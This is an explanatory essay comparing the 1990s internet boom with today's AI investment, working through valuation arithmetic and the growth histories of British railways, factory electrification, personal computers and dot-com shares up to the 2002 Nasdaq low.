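# The 1990s internet boom and today's AI spending: how fast new markets grow and how far share prices run ahead of them

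## How a share price depends on revenue that has not yet arrived

During the internet boom, or dot-com boom, from about 1995 to early 2000, investors in the United States bid up the shares of companies that sold internet access or sold goods or advertising online. The internet was then new to most households. Share prices collapsed over the next two years. Much of the revenue that investors had counted on did arrive, but a decade or more later and often at other companies.

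Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn far larger sums since November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. AI revenue has grown faster than internet revenue did, yet many AI shares have fallen steeply since mid-2026. Comparing the two periods takes some arithmetic, because share prices in both depended mostly on sales that companies had not yet made.

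### Market value and the price ratios

A share is a small part of the ownership of a company. A company's market value is the price of one share times the number of shares. An unlisted company has no daily share price, so its market value is based on the price in its latest share sale. If an investor pays $1 billion for 1% of a company, that values the whole company at $100 billion.

Suppose a company has a market value of $100 billion, annual revenue (sales) of $2 billion and a profit margin of 20%, meaning that it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit after all costs. Its annual profit is $400 million. Its price-to-sales ratio, market value divided by one year's revenue, is 50. Its price-to-earnings ratio, market value divided by one year's profit, is 250. Analysts often quote a "forward" price-to-earnings ratio, which uses next year's expected profit. If they expect profit to grow by 42%,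 the forward ratio is about 176, which makes the share look much cheaper at the same price.

The price-to-sales ratio also depends on which revenue figure is used. Recognised revenue is the sales booked in the accounts for a past period. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year, so it measures the current pace of sales rather than a completed year's total. If the invented company sold $300 million last month, its annualised revenue is $3.6 billion, and using that figure lowers its price-to-sales ratio from 50 to 28 with no extra sales. Fortune's *When the music stops* (2026) lists the reporting of annual recurring revenue, a similar figure for subscriptions, among the flaws in AI company valuations.

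These ratios are even harder to use for young companies, many of which have no profit to divide by. In February 2000 internet companies made up 6% of the value of the US stock market and, taken together, lost money. Ofek and Richardson, in *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, estimated earnings by assigning each group of internet companies the profit margin of its older counterparts. Fifty online sellers with $4.5 billion of revenue had lost $3.6 billion. At the 1.9% margin of ordinary retailers they would have earned $85 million, so their market value of $72.7 billion was 856 times these hypothetical earnings. McKinsey's *Valuing dot-coms* goes too far in calling such shorthand ratios "meaningless" for companies with no earnings and soaring revenue. A ratio of 856 is informative, but it doesn't show how much revenue would justify the price or when that revenue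 would have to arrive.

### The discount rate and the weight of distant years

Investors will pay less than $100 today for $100 in ten years. The yearly return they require, called the discount rate, converts future money into today's value. At 10% a year, $110 in one year and $259 in ten years are each worth $100 today. In *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*, the valuation scholar Aswath Damodaran put the required return in November 2025 at about 8% for large US companies and 9% to 12% for riskier shares.

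When a company's profit grows faster than the discount rate, each later year's profit is worth more today than the year before's. When profit grows more slowly than that, distant years matter less. Suppose the invented company's profit rises by 42% a year for ten years. The first five years of profit are worth about $4.5 billion today, and all ten years about $21 billion. If the company is priced at $100 billion, about $79 billion of that price depends on profit earned after the tenth year.

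Real valuations follow the same pattern. Damodaran, in *Valuing High Growth Firms*, finds that the years after the explicit forecast account for 80%, 90% or even more than 100% of a growth company's value. The figure can exceed 100% because the early years often consume cash, which reduces the total. Damodaran argues that the early years still matter because their growth sets the level from which the far future starts, so a change in those years moves the whole value. He is responding to analysts who consider the method useless because assumptions about the far future outweigh everything else. His argument seems right, so the calculation below concentrates on the revenue the company has to reach by a given year.

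### Working back from the price to the revenue

Required revenue is the revenue a company must reach by a given year for investors who buy at today's share price to earn the return they require, called the discount rate.

1. Over the chosen number of years, market value must grow at the discount rate. It must therefore reach today's market value × (1 + discount rate)^years.
2. At the end of that time market value will also equal the company's profit times whatever price-to-earnings ratio investors then pay, the final ratio.
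3. Profit is revenue times the profit margin. Setting the two expressions for market value equal, and solving for revenue, gives:

Required revenue = market value × (1 + discount rate)^years ÷ (profit margin × final price-to-earnings ratio)

With a discount rate of 10%, a period of ten years, a margin of 20% and a final ratio of 20, the invented company's market value must grow from $100 billion to $259 billion. Each dollar of revenue then supports 0.20 × 20 = $4 of market value, so the company needs about $65 billion of sales. Reaching that from $2 billion requires growth of 42% a year. A doubling time is how long revenue, traffic or spending takes to double at its current growth rate. At 42% it is about two years, so the company must double its sales five times in ten years.

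The final ratio of 20 follows from how a mature company is valued. If its profit grows steadily, the company is worth a multiple of next year's profit equal to the share of profit it can pay out divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. With 80% paid out, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 4%, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04) = 20. The discount rate is lower here because a mature company is usually safer. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, also use 20. They regard it as lenient towards high prices because the economist Jeremy Siegel had argued that 14 was a reasonable long-run figure.

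The formula ignores dividends (the cash a company pays its shareholders) and new shares. Dividends lower the hurdle because they provide part of the shareholder's return. New shares, which young companies issue in large numbers, raise it.

Suppose the invented company spends $3 billion this year on computers that will last six years. This is capital expenditure, money spent on long-lived assets such as cables, buildings and chips. Accountants spread the cost over the computers' useful life, charging $500 million a year against profit, and this yearly charge is called depreciation. The company can therefore report its $400 million profit and still run short of cash. Its operations bring in roughly $900 million of cash, which is the profit plus depreciation, because depreciation lowers profit but is not itself a cash payment. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capital expenditure,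 here minus $2.1 billion. Unless the company has enough savings to cover the shortfall, it must borrow or sell shares.

New shares divide the future company among more owners. If the number of shares rises by 2% a year, there will be 22% more in ten years, and the whole company must then be worth $316 billion for each old share to have earned its 10%. Required revenue rises from $65 billion to $79 billion. The money from selling the new shares may well pay for growth, but that growth is already part of the $79 billion. Shares promised to employees also dilute the owners, and Ofek and Richardson note that internet companies had promised a great many that were not yet included in their market values.

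Changing one input at a time shows how far the answer depends on each:

| Change to the invented case | Required revenue | Growth needed from $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $65 billion in year 10 | 42% a year |
| Discount rate of 12% | $78 billion in year 10 | 44% a year |
| Profit margin of 10% | $130 billion in year 10 | 52% a year |
| Final price-to-earnings ratio of 14 | $93 billion in year 10 | 47% a year |
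| 2% more shares each year | $79 billion in year 10 | 44% a year |
| Dividends of 2% of market value each year | $54 billion in year 10 | 39% a year |
| Fifteen years instead of ten | $104 billion in year 15 | 30% a year |

To check whether growth of 42% a year is plausible, we can use a base rate, which is how often something happened among comparable past cases. Chan and colleagues measured ten-year growth at listed US companies between 1951 and 1998. The fastest 2% raised their sales per share by at least 27.6% a year, and that figure is on the high side because the sample contains only companies that survived the ten years. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates* (2026) gives average growth of 7.0% a year over five years for companies that start with $2 billion to $5 billion of sales.

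Some companies are exceptions, and investors in a boom hope to find them. Google's revenue grew from nearly $1.5 billion in 2003 to more than $21 billion five years later, or over 70% a year, according to Battelle Media's *How on Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years* (2025). The invented company needs only $11 billion after five years. Amazon was an even rarer case. In *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2021) recall their earlier finding that no company with $100 billion of sales had ever grown as fast, for as long, as one analyst was forecasting for Amazon. By 2021, Amazon was on course to reach the forecast level about three years early.

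### The cost of delay

Suppose the invented company reaches $65 billion of sales at the same 20% margin, but in year fifteen instead of year ten. It will still be worth the planned $259 billion then, but investors must discount that sum over five more years. Its value today is therefore $259 billion ÷ 1.1^15, or $62 billion, 38% less than the $100 billion they paid.

If investors are right about a product and the size of its market, but sales arrive five years later than they expected, then at a 10% discount rate they lose as much value as if sales had arrived on time but been 38% lower. A delay of a little over seven years halves the value. The time a market takes to grow therefore matters as much as its final size, although forecasts of new markets tend to focus on size.

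An investor who pays the full $100 billion and expects to wait fifteen years needs $104 billion of sales by then. The same arithmetic holds at any scale. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), a set of valuation slides from New York University, estimates that the AI company Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue to justify a $2 trillion price if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen.

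Even when a company's earnings grow at a healthy rate, the ratio of its share price to earnings can take decades to fall from a very high level. Chan and colleagues calculate how long a share priced at 100 times expected earnings would take to reach a ratio of 20 while returning 10% a year to its holder. If earnings grow by 29.2% a year, it takes ten years. If they grow by 14.7%, a rate that only a quarter of surviving companies beat over a decade, it takes 38 years.

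### Overvalued shares, excess capacity and failed technology

People who call a boom a mistake may mean that the shares are overvalued, that companies have built too much, or that the technology will not work. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A share is overvalued when its price is higher than later profits justify. A high ratio does not prove overvaluation, as the Google case shows, and neither does a later fall in price. Ofek and Richardson thought internet shares were irrationally expensive, but they concede that a fall may reflect changed expectations of profit or a changed discount rate. A better test is whether the required revenue was within reach when investors bought the shares, both for the company and for all its competitors at once. Damodaran calls it a "big market delusion" when investors back each of many rivals on a plausible story, though the market could never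 be large enough to give all of them the revenue they need.

Overbuilding means building more physical capacity than customers will pay for before it ages or its price collapses. A company can overbuild while its shares are cheap, and a company that owns hardly any equipment can have overvalued shares. Delay hurts equipment more than shares. In the invented case, a five-year wait costs the shareholder 38% but uses up five of the six years that the company's computers will last. For AI, this risk falls largely on the large cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, the four biggest builders of data centres.

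Supplier financing makes overbuilding harder to see. When a seller lends to its customers or invests in them, and they spend the money on its products, critics call it circular financing. The sales are real, but they may exceed what those customers could pay for out of their own income.

A technology that does what its makers promised and that customers keep using does not guarantee shareholders a good return. CFA Institute's *Repricing the AI Narrative* (2026) treats it as given that AI will transform business operations, but leaves open whether it will support sustainable economic profits, meaning profits above the return that investors require. Internet shares collapsed after 2000, and much of the newly laid fibre-optic cable carried no traffic. Yet the internet worked, and online retail and advertising went on to devastate shops and newspapers, as Damodaran recalls in his slides on AI.

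A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what reasonable expectations of profit support, followed by a collapse. Economists dispute both this definition and whether anyone can identify a bubble in advance. Robert Shiller, quoted in the radio station WESA's *Economics Nobel* (2013), defines a bubble by the way enthusiasm over rising prices spreads from person to person. Eugene Fama, in a passage that *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) set out to test, accepts the word only for an irrational rise that "implies a predictable strong decline".

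## How long railways, electricity and computers took to become large markets

In the hypothetical case above, a five-year delay in sales cost shareholders 38% of their money, so investors need to know how long new markets have usually taken to grow. The answer depends on where they start counting. The product clock runs from an invention to the first sales of something built on it, the market clock from those first sales to a large market, and the productivity clock from a large market to a measurable rise in what workers and machines produce.

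### Britain's Railway Mania

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. By 1845 the industry had about 2,400 miles of line and took in £6 million a year, a little over 1% of national income. Investors then committed money to a far larger network in a boom known as the Railway Mania.

In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calculates how much revenue railway investors in the 1840s needed, using arithmetic close to the required-revenue formula. Supporters of the boom talked of spending at a rate that would have taken total investment to about £400 million by the end of 1850. They hoped for dividends of 10%, so profits had to reach £40 million a year. If running costs took a third of revenue, the railways needed £60 million a year in revenue, ten times the figure for 1845. Their actual revenue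 in 1850 was £12.7 million.

The £60 million is Odlyzko's inference and the top of his range, and no investor is known to have written it down. Even a cautious investor in late 1846, who counted only the lines that Parliament had already approved, needed about £30 million.

Promoters forecast each line's revenue because Parliament had to authorise it. They hired "traffic takers", who counted the stagecoach passengers on the existing road and doubled the number. Odlyzko estimates that the forecasts for the roughly 8,000 miles authorised between 1844 and 1846 implied £18 million of new revenue, which would have brought the whole industry's revenue to about £25 million by 1850. The railways earned half that total. The same method had predicted revenue well in the 1830s, but only because several large errors happened to cancel out.

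In 1846, passenger numbers on thirteen established railway lines were 230% of the original estimates. But revenue was roughly as predicted, because people took shorter trips than the forecasters had assumed and many paid less per mile. Almost everyone at the time, including opponents of the boom, believed that traffic on the early railways had far exceeded the forecasts.

| Year | Miles in service | Capital invested to date | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
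|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | £67.5 million | £4.5 million | £2,202 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | £88.5 million | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £204.4 million | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £245.8 million | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
| 1855 | 8,280 | £297.6 million | £20.5 million | £2,476 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £348.1 million | £26.4 million | £2,530 |

These figures, which Odlyzko compiled, show how railway shareholders could lose money while traffic grew every year. In 1850 revenue was 5.2% of the capital invested. Running costs took roughly two-fifths of that revenue, leaving a return of about 3%. British government bonds paid much the same with far less risk.

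An index of railway share prices fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, while railway revenue rose 87%, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). Promoters had told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines cost 50% to 100% more and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders, and the public blamed him for the crash. Odlyzko argues convincingly that such frauds hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them.

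Railway construction spending kept rising for two years after share prices peaked, reaching £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP, in 1847. Investors had paid only a small deposit on each share and promised the rest in instalments (Odlyzko 2012, *Charles Mackay’s own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*), so companies kept collecting money as the shares fell. Finishing a half-built line also made sense, because even a small return was better than none.

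Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, disputes that railway shares were mispriced. He compared railways with twenty large companies in other industries in each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. After he allowed for dividends, later dividend growth and risk, railway shares were not significantly more expensive than the others in any week. Dividends at the established railways rose from 4.3% of the shares' face value in early 1843 to 7.2% in July 1847, after share prices had peaked, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

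Campbell's result is weaker evidence against a bubble than it looks. His sample contains only railways already running in 1843 and the companies that absorbed them, whereas much of the new money went into lines that did not yet exist. His test also assumes that investors knew how dividends would grow. When he allowed only for current dividends and risk, railways were significantly more expensive for between 31 and 110 weeks, depending on the form of the equation. Buyers of an established line in 1845 may well have paid a sensible price for the next two years' dividends, but the industry as a whole still needed more revenue than the country could supply by 1850.

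The enthusiasts were nearly right about the network's eventual size. They expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles by 1850 or 1851, but it peaked in the early 1920s, at about 24,000 miles including Ireland. Revenue reached £109.4 million in 1905, far above the £60 million that the boom had required half a century earlier. Part of the growth came from another wave of building in the 1860s, which added about as much mileage as the 1840s had, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022).

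In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) describes the smaller British railway mania of the 1830s as both wildly speculative and profitable. Share prices collapsed at first, but the lines later earned good returns, which encouraged people to buy railway shares again in the 1840s. The 1830s building had increased railway revenue roughly tenfold in about six years, from almost nothing. A second tenfold rise would have taken it from 1% of national income to more than 10%.

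### Electric power in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. By 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* The economic historian Paul David made this slow start famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), an essay written when economists were struggling to find any benefit from computers in the productivity figures.

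Factory owners had a good reason to wait. In the steam-powered factories described in *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), one large engine turned steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to rows of machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and connected it to the same shafts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Where steam engines were large and efficient, the change saved little unless cheap power was available from a distant river. Later, engineers divided the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

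The large gains came with that last step. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange machines in the order materials moved through them. Workers could alter one department without stopping the others. But an owner needed a new building to get the full benefit. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, conclude that scrapping a serviceable old building was usually unprofitable. Electricity prices also mattered, and they fell substantially in real terms only from about 1914 to 1917, as large central power stations replaced factories' own generators.

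The horsepower of electric motors in American factories, which Atack and Bateman tabulate in *Power in manufacturing*, can be divided by Devine's totals for all factory drive power to give the electric share:

| Year | Electric motors, thousand horsepower | Share of factory drive power | Doubling time over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 15 | 0.3% | – |
| 1899 | 494 | 5% | 2.0 years |
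| 1909 | 4,582 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 53% | 5.7 years |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 78% | 9.0 years |

Factories took longer to become a large market for power companies than for motor makers. In 1909 factories still generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1929 they bought the electricity for 64% of that capacity.

Productivity growth sped up later still. For about three decades, American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in thirteen of fourteen industry groups. David and Wright attribute only part of this to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before, and employers had new reasons to hire carefully and keep experienced workers.

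### Personal computers

Personal computers went from invention to product much faster. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, hobbyists could buy a computer kit by 1975, and ready-built machines followed in 1977. Apple's sales give an idea of the earliest growth. They rose from less than $1 million in 1977 to $48 million in 1979 and $117 million in 1980, in financial years ending in September.

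For the industry as a whole, *Time* magazine's *The Computer Moves In* (1983) gave these figures, the last of them an estimate by the research firm Dataquest:

| Year | Personal computers sold | Revenue | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 724,000 | $1.8 billion | about $2,500 |
| 1981 | 1.4 million | just under $3 billion | about $2,100 |
| 1982 | 2.8 million | $4.9 billion | about $1,750 |

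The number of machines doubled every year, but prices fell, so revenue took about seventeen months to double. Growth then slowed. Manufacturers shipped about 125 million computers in 2001, which implies that shipments had doubled every three and a half years on average since 1982, still fast for such a large market. The US Census Bureau found a computer in 8% of American homes in 1984 and in 51% by 2000, 25 years after the first kits.

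Picking the right company was hard even for people who foresaw the growth of personal computers. *Time* counted more than 100 firms selling them in 1982, and most of those firms soon disappeared. Apple's sales reached $1.9 billion in 1985 and were no higher a year later. Much of the industry's profit went to Intel, which made the processors, and to Microsoft, which wrote the operating system.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

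### Which clock matters to a shareholder

| | Product clock | Market clock | Productivity clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, Britain | 26 years, from the first steam locomotive on rails (1804) to the Liverpool and Manchester (1830) | 15 years to revenue of 1% of national income (1845) | Rapid economic growth from about 1850; the railways' part in it is disputed |
| Electric power, US factories | 51 years, from Faraday's generator (1831) to Edison's first sales (1882) | 36 years from the first factory motor (1883) to half of drive power (1919) | Under 10 years, with the surge of the 1920s |
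| Personal computers, US | 4 years, from the microprocessor (1971) to the first kits (1975) | 25 years to half of homes (2000) | No wait on this measure: productivity growth rose from about 1995, before half of homes had one |

The date when a market became large depends on the threshold chosen, and a different threshold would move it by years. Under any reasonable threshold, though, the time a market takes to become large determines a shareholder's return. The product usually exists by the time a company sells shares to the public, and a supplier gets paid when a factory buys a motor, whether or not the factory then produces more. American factories more than tripled their electric motor capacity between 1909 and 1919, before their productivity surged. Slow productivity gains can still hurt suppliers indirectly, because customers who see no gain buy less. Old factory buildings delayed both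 the purchase of motors and the benefit from them.

Railway shareholders discovered that a large market does not guarantee a good return. Revenue also has to be large relative to the capital that produced it, and it has to go to the company whose shares the investor owns.

### Do newer technologies spread faster?

The broadest evidence on how quickly countries adopt new technologies comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), for which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn collected data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Records of first use are often missing, so they estimated when each country adopted a technology from the curve of its later use. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies had shorter lags than older ones, so the dates for railways and dynamos may overstate how long a new technology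 will take to spread.

The objection is correct about adoption. But Comin and Hobijn measured the time from a technology's invention until a country adopts it, and their average includes many poor countries that adopted late. It does not measure how long sales take to become large in the country where a product first succeeds. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

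British railway revenue doubled roughly every 1.8 years in the 1830s, electric motor capacity every two years in the 1890s, and personal-computer revenue every 1.4 years in the early 1980s. These are different measures, but the early pace of growth seems to have changed surprisingly little in 150 years. Growth then held up better for personal computers than for railways. Personal-computer revenue went on to double every three and a half years for two decades, perhaps because a buyer needed only a desk and a socket. The doubling time for railway revenue rose to almost five years between 1845 and 1850, and to more than nine in the following decade.

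An investor can therefore reasonably expect a newer technology to take less time to become a large market. It is much riskier to assume that the early doubling time will last. People in the 1840s also believed that life had speeded up, and talked of "railway speed" much as investors in the 1990s talked of "internet time". If railway revenue had kept growing at its 1830s pace, it would have reached £60 million in 1851, but it reached £14.4 million.

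## Internet companies and their share prices, 1995 to 2002

On 9 August 1995 Netscape, a Californian company sixteen months old, sold shares to the public for the first time. Its web browser, Navigator, had more than 70% of the market, but the company had never made a profit. Netscape offered 5 million shares at $28 each, according to The 1995 Blog (2020), and demand was so strong that trading could not begin for almost two hours. The first buyers on the open market paid $71, and the shares closed that day at $58.25. The Wall Street Journal noted that Netscape took about a minute to reach a market value of $2.7 billion, which had taken the arms maker General Dynamics 43 years.

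Netscape raised only $140 million, before fees. The same shares were worth $291 million at the closing price, so the investors who had been able to buy at $28 gained $151 million in a day. The jump brought the company publicity. Fortune's *Remembering Netscape* (2015) calls the listing "the spark that touched off the Internet boom".

Sixteen months later Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. He raised the question only briefly in a long dinner speech, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1996), but share prices fell around the world within hours. The economist David Jones told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that Greenspan was looking ahead, because if shares climbed much further, the Federal Reserve would no longer be able to raise interest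 rates without causing a crash.

Prices soon recovered. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the shares on the exchange where most young technology companies listed, stood at about 1,300 on the day of the speech. It later rose to almost four times that level, but in October 2002 it was lower than it had been on the day of the speech.

### The listings of 1998 to 2000

Jay Ritter, a finance scholar at the University of Florida, keeps a record of American listings since 1980. The table's first five columns come from Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026). The price-to-sales ratios use each share's closing price on its first day of trading. The last column applies the required-revenue formula to those ratios, with a 10% discount rate, a 20% profit margin and a final price-to-earnings ratio of 20.

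| Year | Technology listings | Average first-day gain | Companies with a profit | Median price-to-sales ratio | Sales growth needed each year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 205 | 31% | 71% | 5.8 | 14% |
| 1996 | 276 | 20% | 47% | 8.2 | 18% |
| 1997 | 174 | 17% | 50% | 5.7 | 14% |
| 1998 | 113 | 39% | 36% | 11.9 | 23% |
| 1999 | 370 | 87% | 14% | 43.0 | 39% |
| 2000 | 261 | 69% | 14% | 49.5 | 41% |
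| 2001 | 24 | 23% | 30% | 13.4 | 24% |
| 2002 | 20 | 9% | 40% | 3.1 | 7% |

Until 1998 share prices were high but not absurd. Then the median price-to-sales ratio more than tripled in a year, while the companies became younger and smaller. The median technology company that listed in 1999 was four years old and had sales of $12 million. From 2001 to 2025 the median ratio peaked at 21.8, in 2020.

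Between 1980 and 1994, the shares of only 6 of 1,055 technology companies doubled in price on their first day of trading, compared with 184 of 631 in 1999 and 2000. The companies that listed in those two years raised $76 billion by selling shares, and investors valued them at $967 billion at the end of their first day.

Almost no companies had ever grown fast enough to justify these prices. Half of the technology companies that listed in 1999 had to raise their sales by at least 39% a year, well above the 27.6% threshold for the fastest-growing 2% of companies in Chan and colleagues' data. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because a company with $12 million of sales can grow faster than a large one. But the assumed profit margin of 20% was generous, since only one company in seven made any profit.

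### What the whole sector had to earn

New companies are an extreme group, so a fairer test includes companies that had been trading for some time. Ofek and Richardson started with 400 listed companies that did only internet business. They report that the 266 with accounts for 1999 had combined sales of $27.4 billion, a net loss of $9.9 billion and, in February 2000, a market value of $943 billion, about 34 times sales.

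If the companies had had the same profit margins as their older counterparts, which averaged 5.7%, they would have earned about $1.6 billion. Their market value was 605 times that amount. The ratio ranged from 91 for online financial services to 6,400 for two companies that ran several kinds of internet business.

For the price-to-earnings ratio to fall from 605 to 20 over ten years, profit had to grow by 40.6% a year even if shareholders earned no return. If shareholders required 16% a year, which Ofek and Richardson consider more reasonable for such risky shares, profit had to grow by 63.1% a year. Only 2% of American companies had raised their profit by 31.3% a year or more over a decade. Those were individual companies identified after they had succeeded, whereas justifying the prices of February 2000 required even faster growth from an entire sector whose companies were competing with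 each other.

The required-revenue formula turns these rates into sales:

| Assumptions for the sector | Required revenue in 2010 | Growth needed from $27.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 5.7%, discount rate of 16% | $3.7 trillion | 63% a year |
| Margin of 5.7%, discount rate of 10% | $2.2 trillion | 55% a year |
| Margin of 20%, discount rate of 10% | $610 billion | 36% a year |

At the first of these settings, the internet companies would have needed sales equal to more than a third of American output, which was about $10 trillion in 2000. The last row is the most favorable to investors. Ofek and Richardson call the margins of older industries a best case, because the internet companies were losing money, but they acknowledge that some of these companies planned to earn higher margins than their older rivals. A company that sells software or advertising space can reach a 20% margin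 because each extra sale adds little cost, but an online grocer can't.

Ofek and Richardson tested whether internet companies looked expensive because they had listed very young. Age explained less than 1% of the differences in price-to-earnings ratios between them. Investors were also actively trading at these prices. Internet shares made up about 19% of daily trading, three times their proportion of the market's value.

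### Why losses looked like an investment

Investors and entrepreneurs justified the prices with a strategy they called Get Big Fast, in which a company spends whatever it takes to win customers before its rivals do and earns its profit later. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, trace the strategy to academic work on markets in which the first large company has a lasting advantage. That company's costs per sale may fall as it grows, and its service may become more useful as more people join, which economists call a network effect.

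Suppose an online shop spends $50 on advertising and discounts to win a customer who then brings in $10 of profit a year. Accountants subtract the $50 at once, so a fast-growing shop reports a loss. If the customer stays for ten years, the profits are worth $61 today at a discount rate of 10%, which is more than the shop spent. If a rival takes the customer after three years, the profits are worth only $25, and the shop loses half of what it spent.

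Investors could therefore count users instead of profit, as long as the users stayed. Several accounting studies that Goldfarb and colleagues cite found that website traffic helped predict a company's share price, even after accounting for traditional measures. Counting users made sense for some businesses. An auction site gains from every extra buyer and seller, and a rival site with neither is of little use. A shop that sells toys or dog food has much less protection because its customers can quickly compare prices elsewhere.

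Business magazines mostly ignored this distinction. Bolton and Heath, cited by Goldfarb and colleagues, found that the business press presented the advantage of moving first much more favourably than the academic literature did, and that managers who read more of that press believed in it more. In November 1999 Toby Lenk, who ran the online toy shop eToys, dismissed competition from Toys "R" Us and Wal-Mart, saying "We have first mover advantage". The same month, a venture capitalist said that the third company in a market was hardly worth bothering with.

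Evidence that could test the belief in first movers took years to arrive. For Christmas 1998 the research firm Jupiter predicted online sales of $2.3 billion, and shoppers spent more. Journalists judged the season by revenue and customer numbers, and one Fortune article cited the sales as proof that companies were "making money", although they were losing money. Most reports blamed the season's problems on overloaded websites and late deliveries, so online shops spent heavily on computers, staff and advertising for the following year. The belief also kept some rivals out, which delayed the competition that would have tested it.

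### How the fall spread

Julie Wainwright, head of the online pet shop Pets.com, predicted that 1999 would be "a make-it-or-break-it Christmas" for internet retailers. Their sales doubled or trebled, but they still made no profit, and they could no longer blame this on being new. The Nasdaq rose for ten more weeks. On 10 March 2000 it reached 5,132 during the day and ended at 5,048.62, its highest close of the boom and about five times its level when Netscape listed.

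Ten days later the financial weekly Barron's warned on its cover that internet companies were fast running out of cash. A company that loses money every month pays its bills with money from its last share sale. While its share price is high, it can raise more by selling a few shares. If the price falls by 80%, it must sell five times as many to raise the same amount, and investors who see that it needs the money to survive may refuse to buy. Falling prices weakened the companies, which gave investors a further reason to sell. In the week ending 14 April the Nasdaq fell by 25%.

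After that week, new companies lost access to money gradually. Goldfarb and colleagues count 27 listings of internet companies backed by venture capital in the second and third quarters of 2000, and venture capital funds raised another $16.5 billion for new investments. But there were no internet listings in the fourth quarter, compared with 44 in the third quarter of 1999. Investors promised $15.1 billion to funds for internet companies in the last three months of 1999, but only $283 million between July and September 2001. Pets.com listed in February 2000 and closed that November.

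The closures then spread to companies that had been selling to start-ups. About 250 of the 400 companies on Ofek and Richardson's list sold mainly to other businesses, with products such as software, web design, network services and online advertising. It is hard to establish how much of their revenue came from other internet companies, but Super Bowl advertising, the most expensive on American television, gives some idea of how quickly such customers disappeared. At least twelve internet companies advertised during the game in January 2000, and three did a year later. Telecommunications companies, many of which had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, also cut their orders.

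Sun Microsystems was profitable, but the fall hit it almost as hard. It made servers, the powerful computers that run websites, and much of its growth had come from the internet boom. In the year after its autumn 2000 meeting with analysts, its shares fell by 80% and its quarterly revenue by 43%, according to Computerwoche's *Sun shines on silver anniversary*. Nearly all of its senior managers pleaded with the chief executive, Scott McNealy, to scale back. He repeatedly refused because he was convinced that the economy would soon recover, according to DQIndia's *Sun A CEO's Last Stand*.

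McNealy was much more sceptical about his own company's share price. In 2002 he asked investors who had bought Sun at $64 a share, ten times its yearly revenue, what they had been thinking. He calculated that to pay them back in ten years, Sun would have had to pay out all its revenue as dividends (The Felder Report, *What Were You Thinking Part Deux*, 2020). It could have spent nothing on materials, its 39,000 employees or research, yet its revenue would have had to hold steady. Neither Sun nor its shareholders could have paid any tax.

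His arithmetic leaves out growth, which is what buyers were paying for. With growth included, a price of ten times sales is demanding but not ridiculous. To justify that price at a discount rate of 10%, Sun needed to raise its sales by 21% a year for ten years if its margin was 20%, or by 29% a year if its margin was 10%, which is closer to what computer makers usually earn. Some companies have grown that fast, but very few as large as Sun. The ratio is also a poor guide to timing. In March 2000, 30 of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, traded above ten times revenue. In July 2020, The Felder Report counted 37, and the Nasdaq rose by about half over the next sixteen months.

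### Recession and recovery

The Nasdaq fell 78% from its peak to its lowest close, 1,114, on 9 October 2002. Goldfarb and colleagues put the fall in the value of its shares at $4.4 trillion. PBS's *Chart-Topping Pops* puts shareholders' losses at $4 trillion to $6 trillion.

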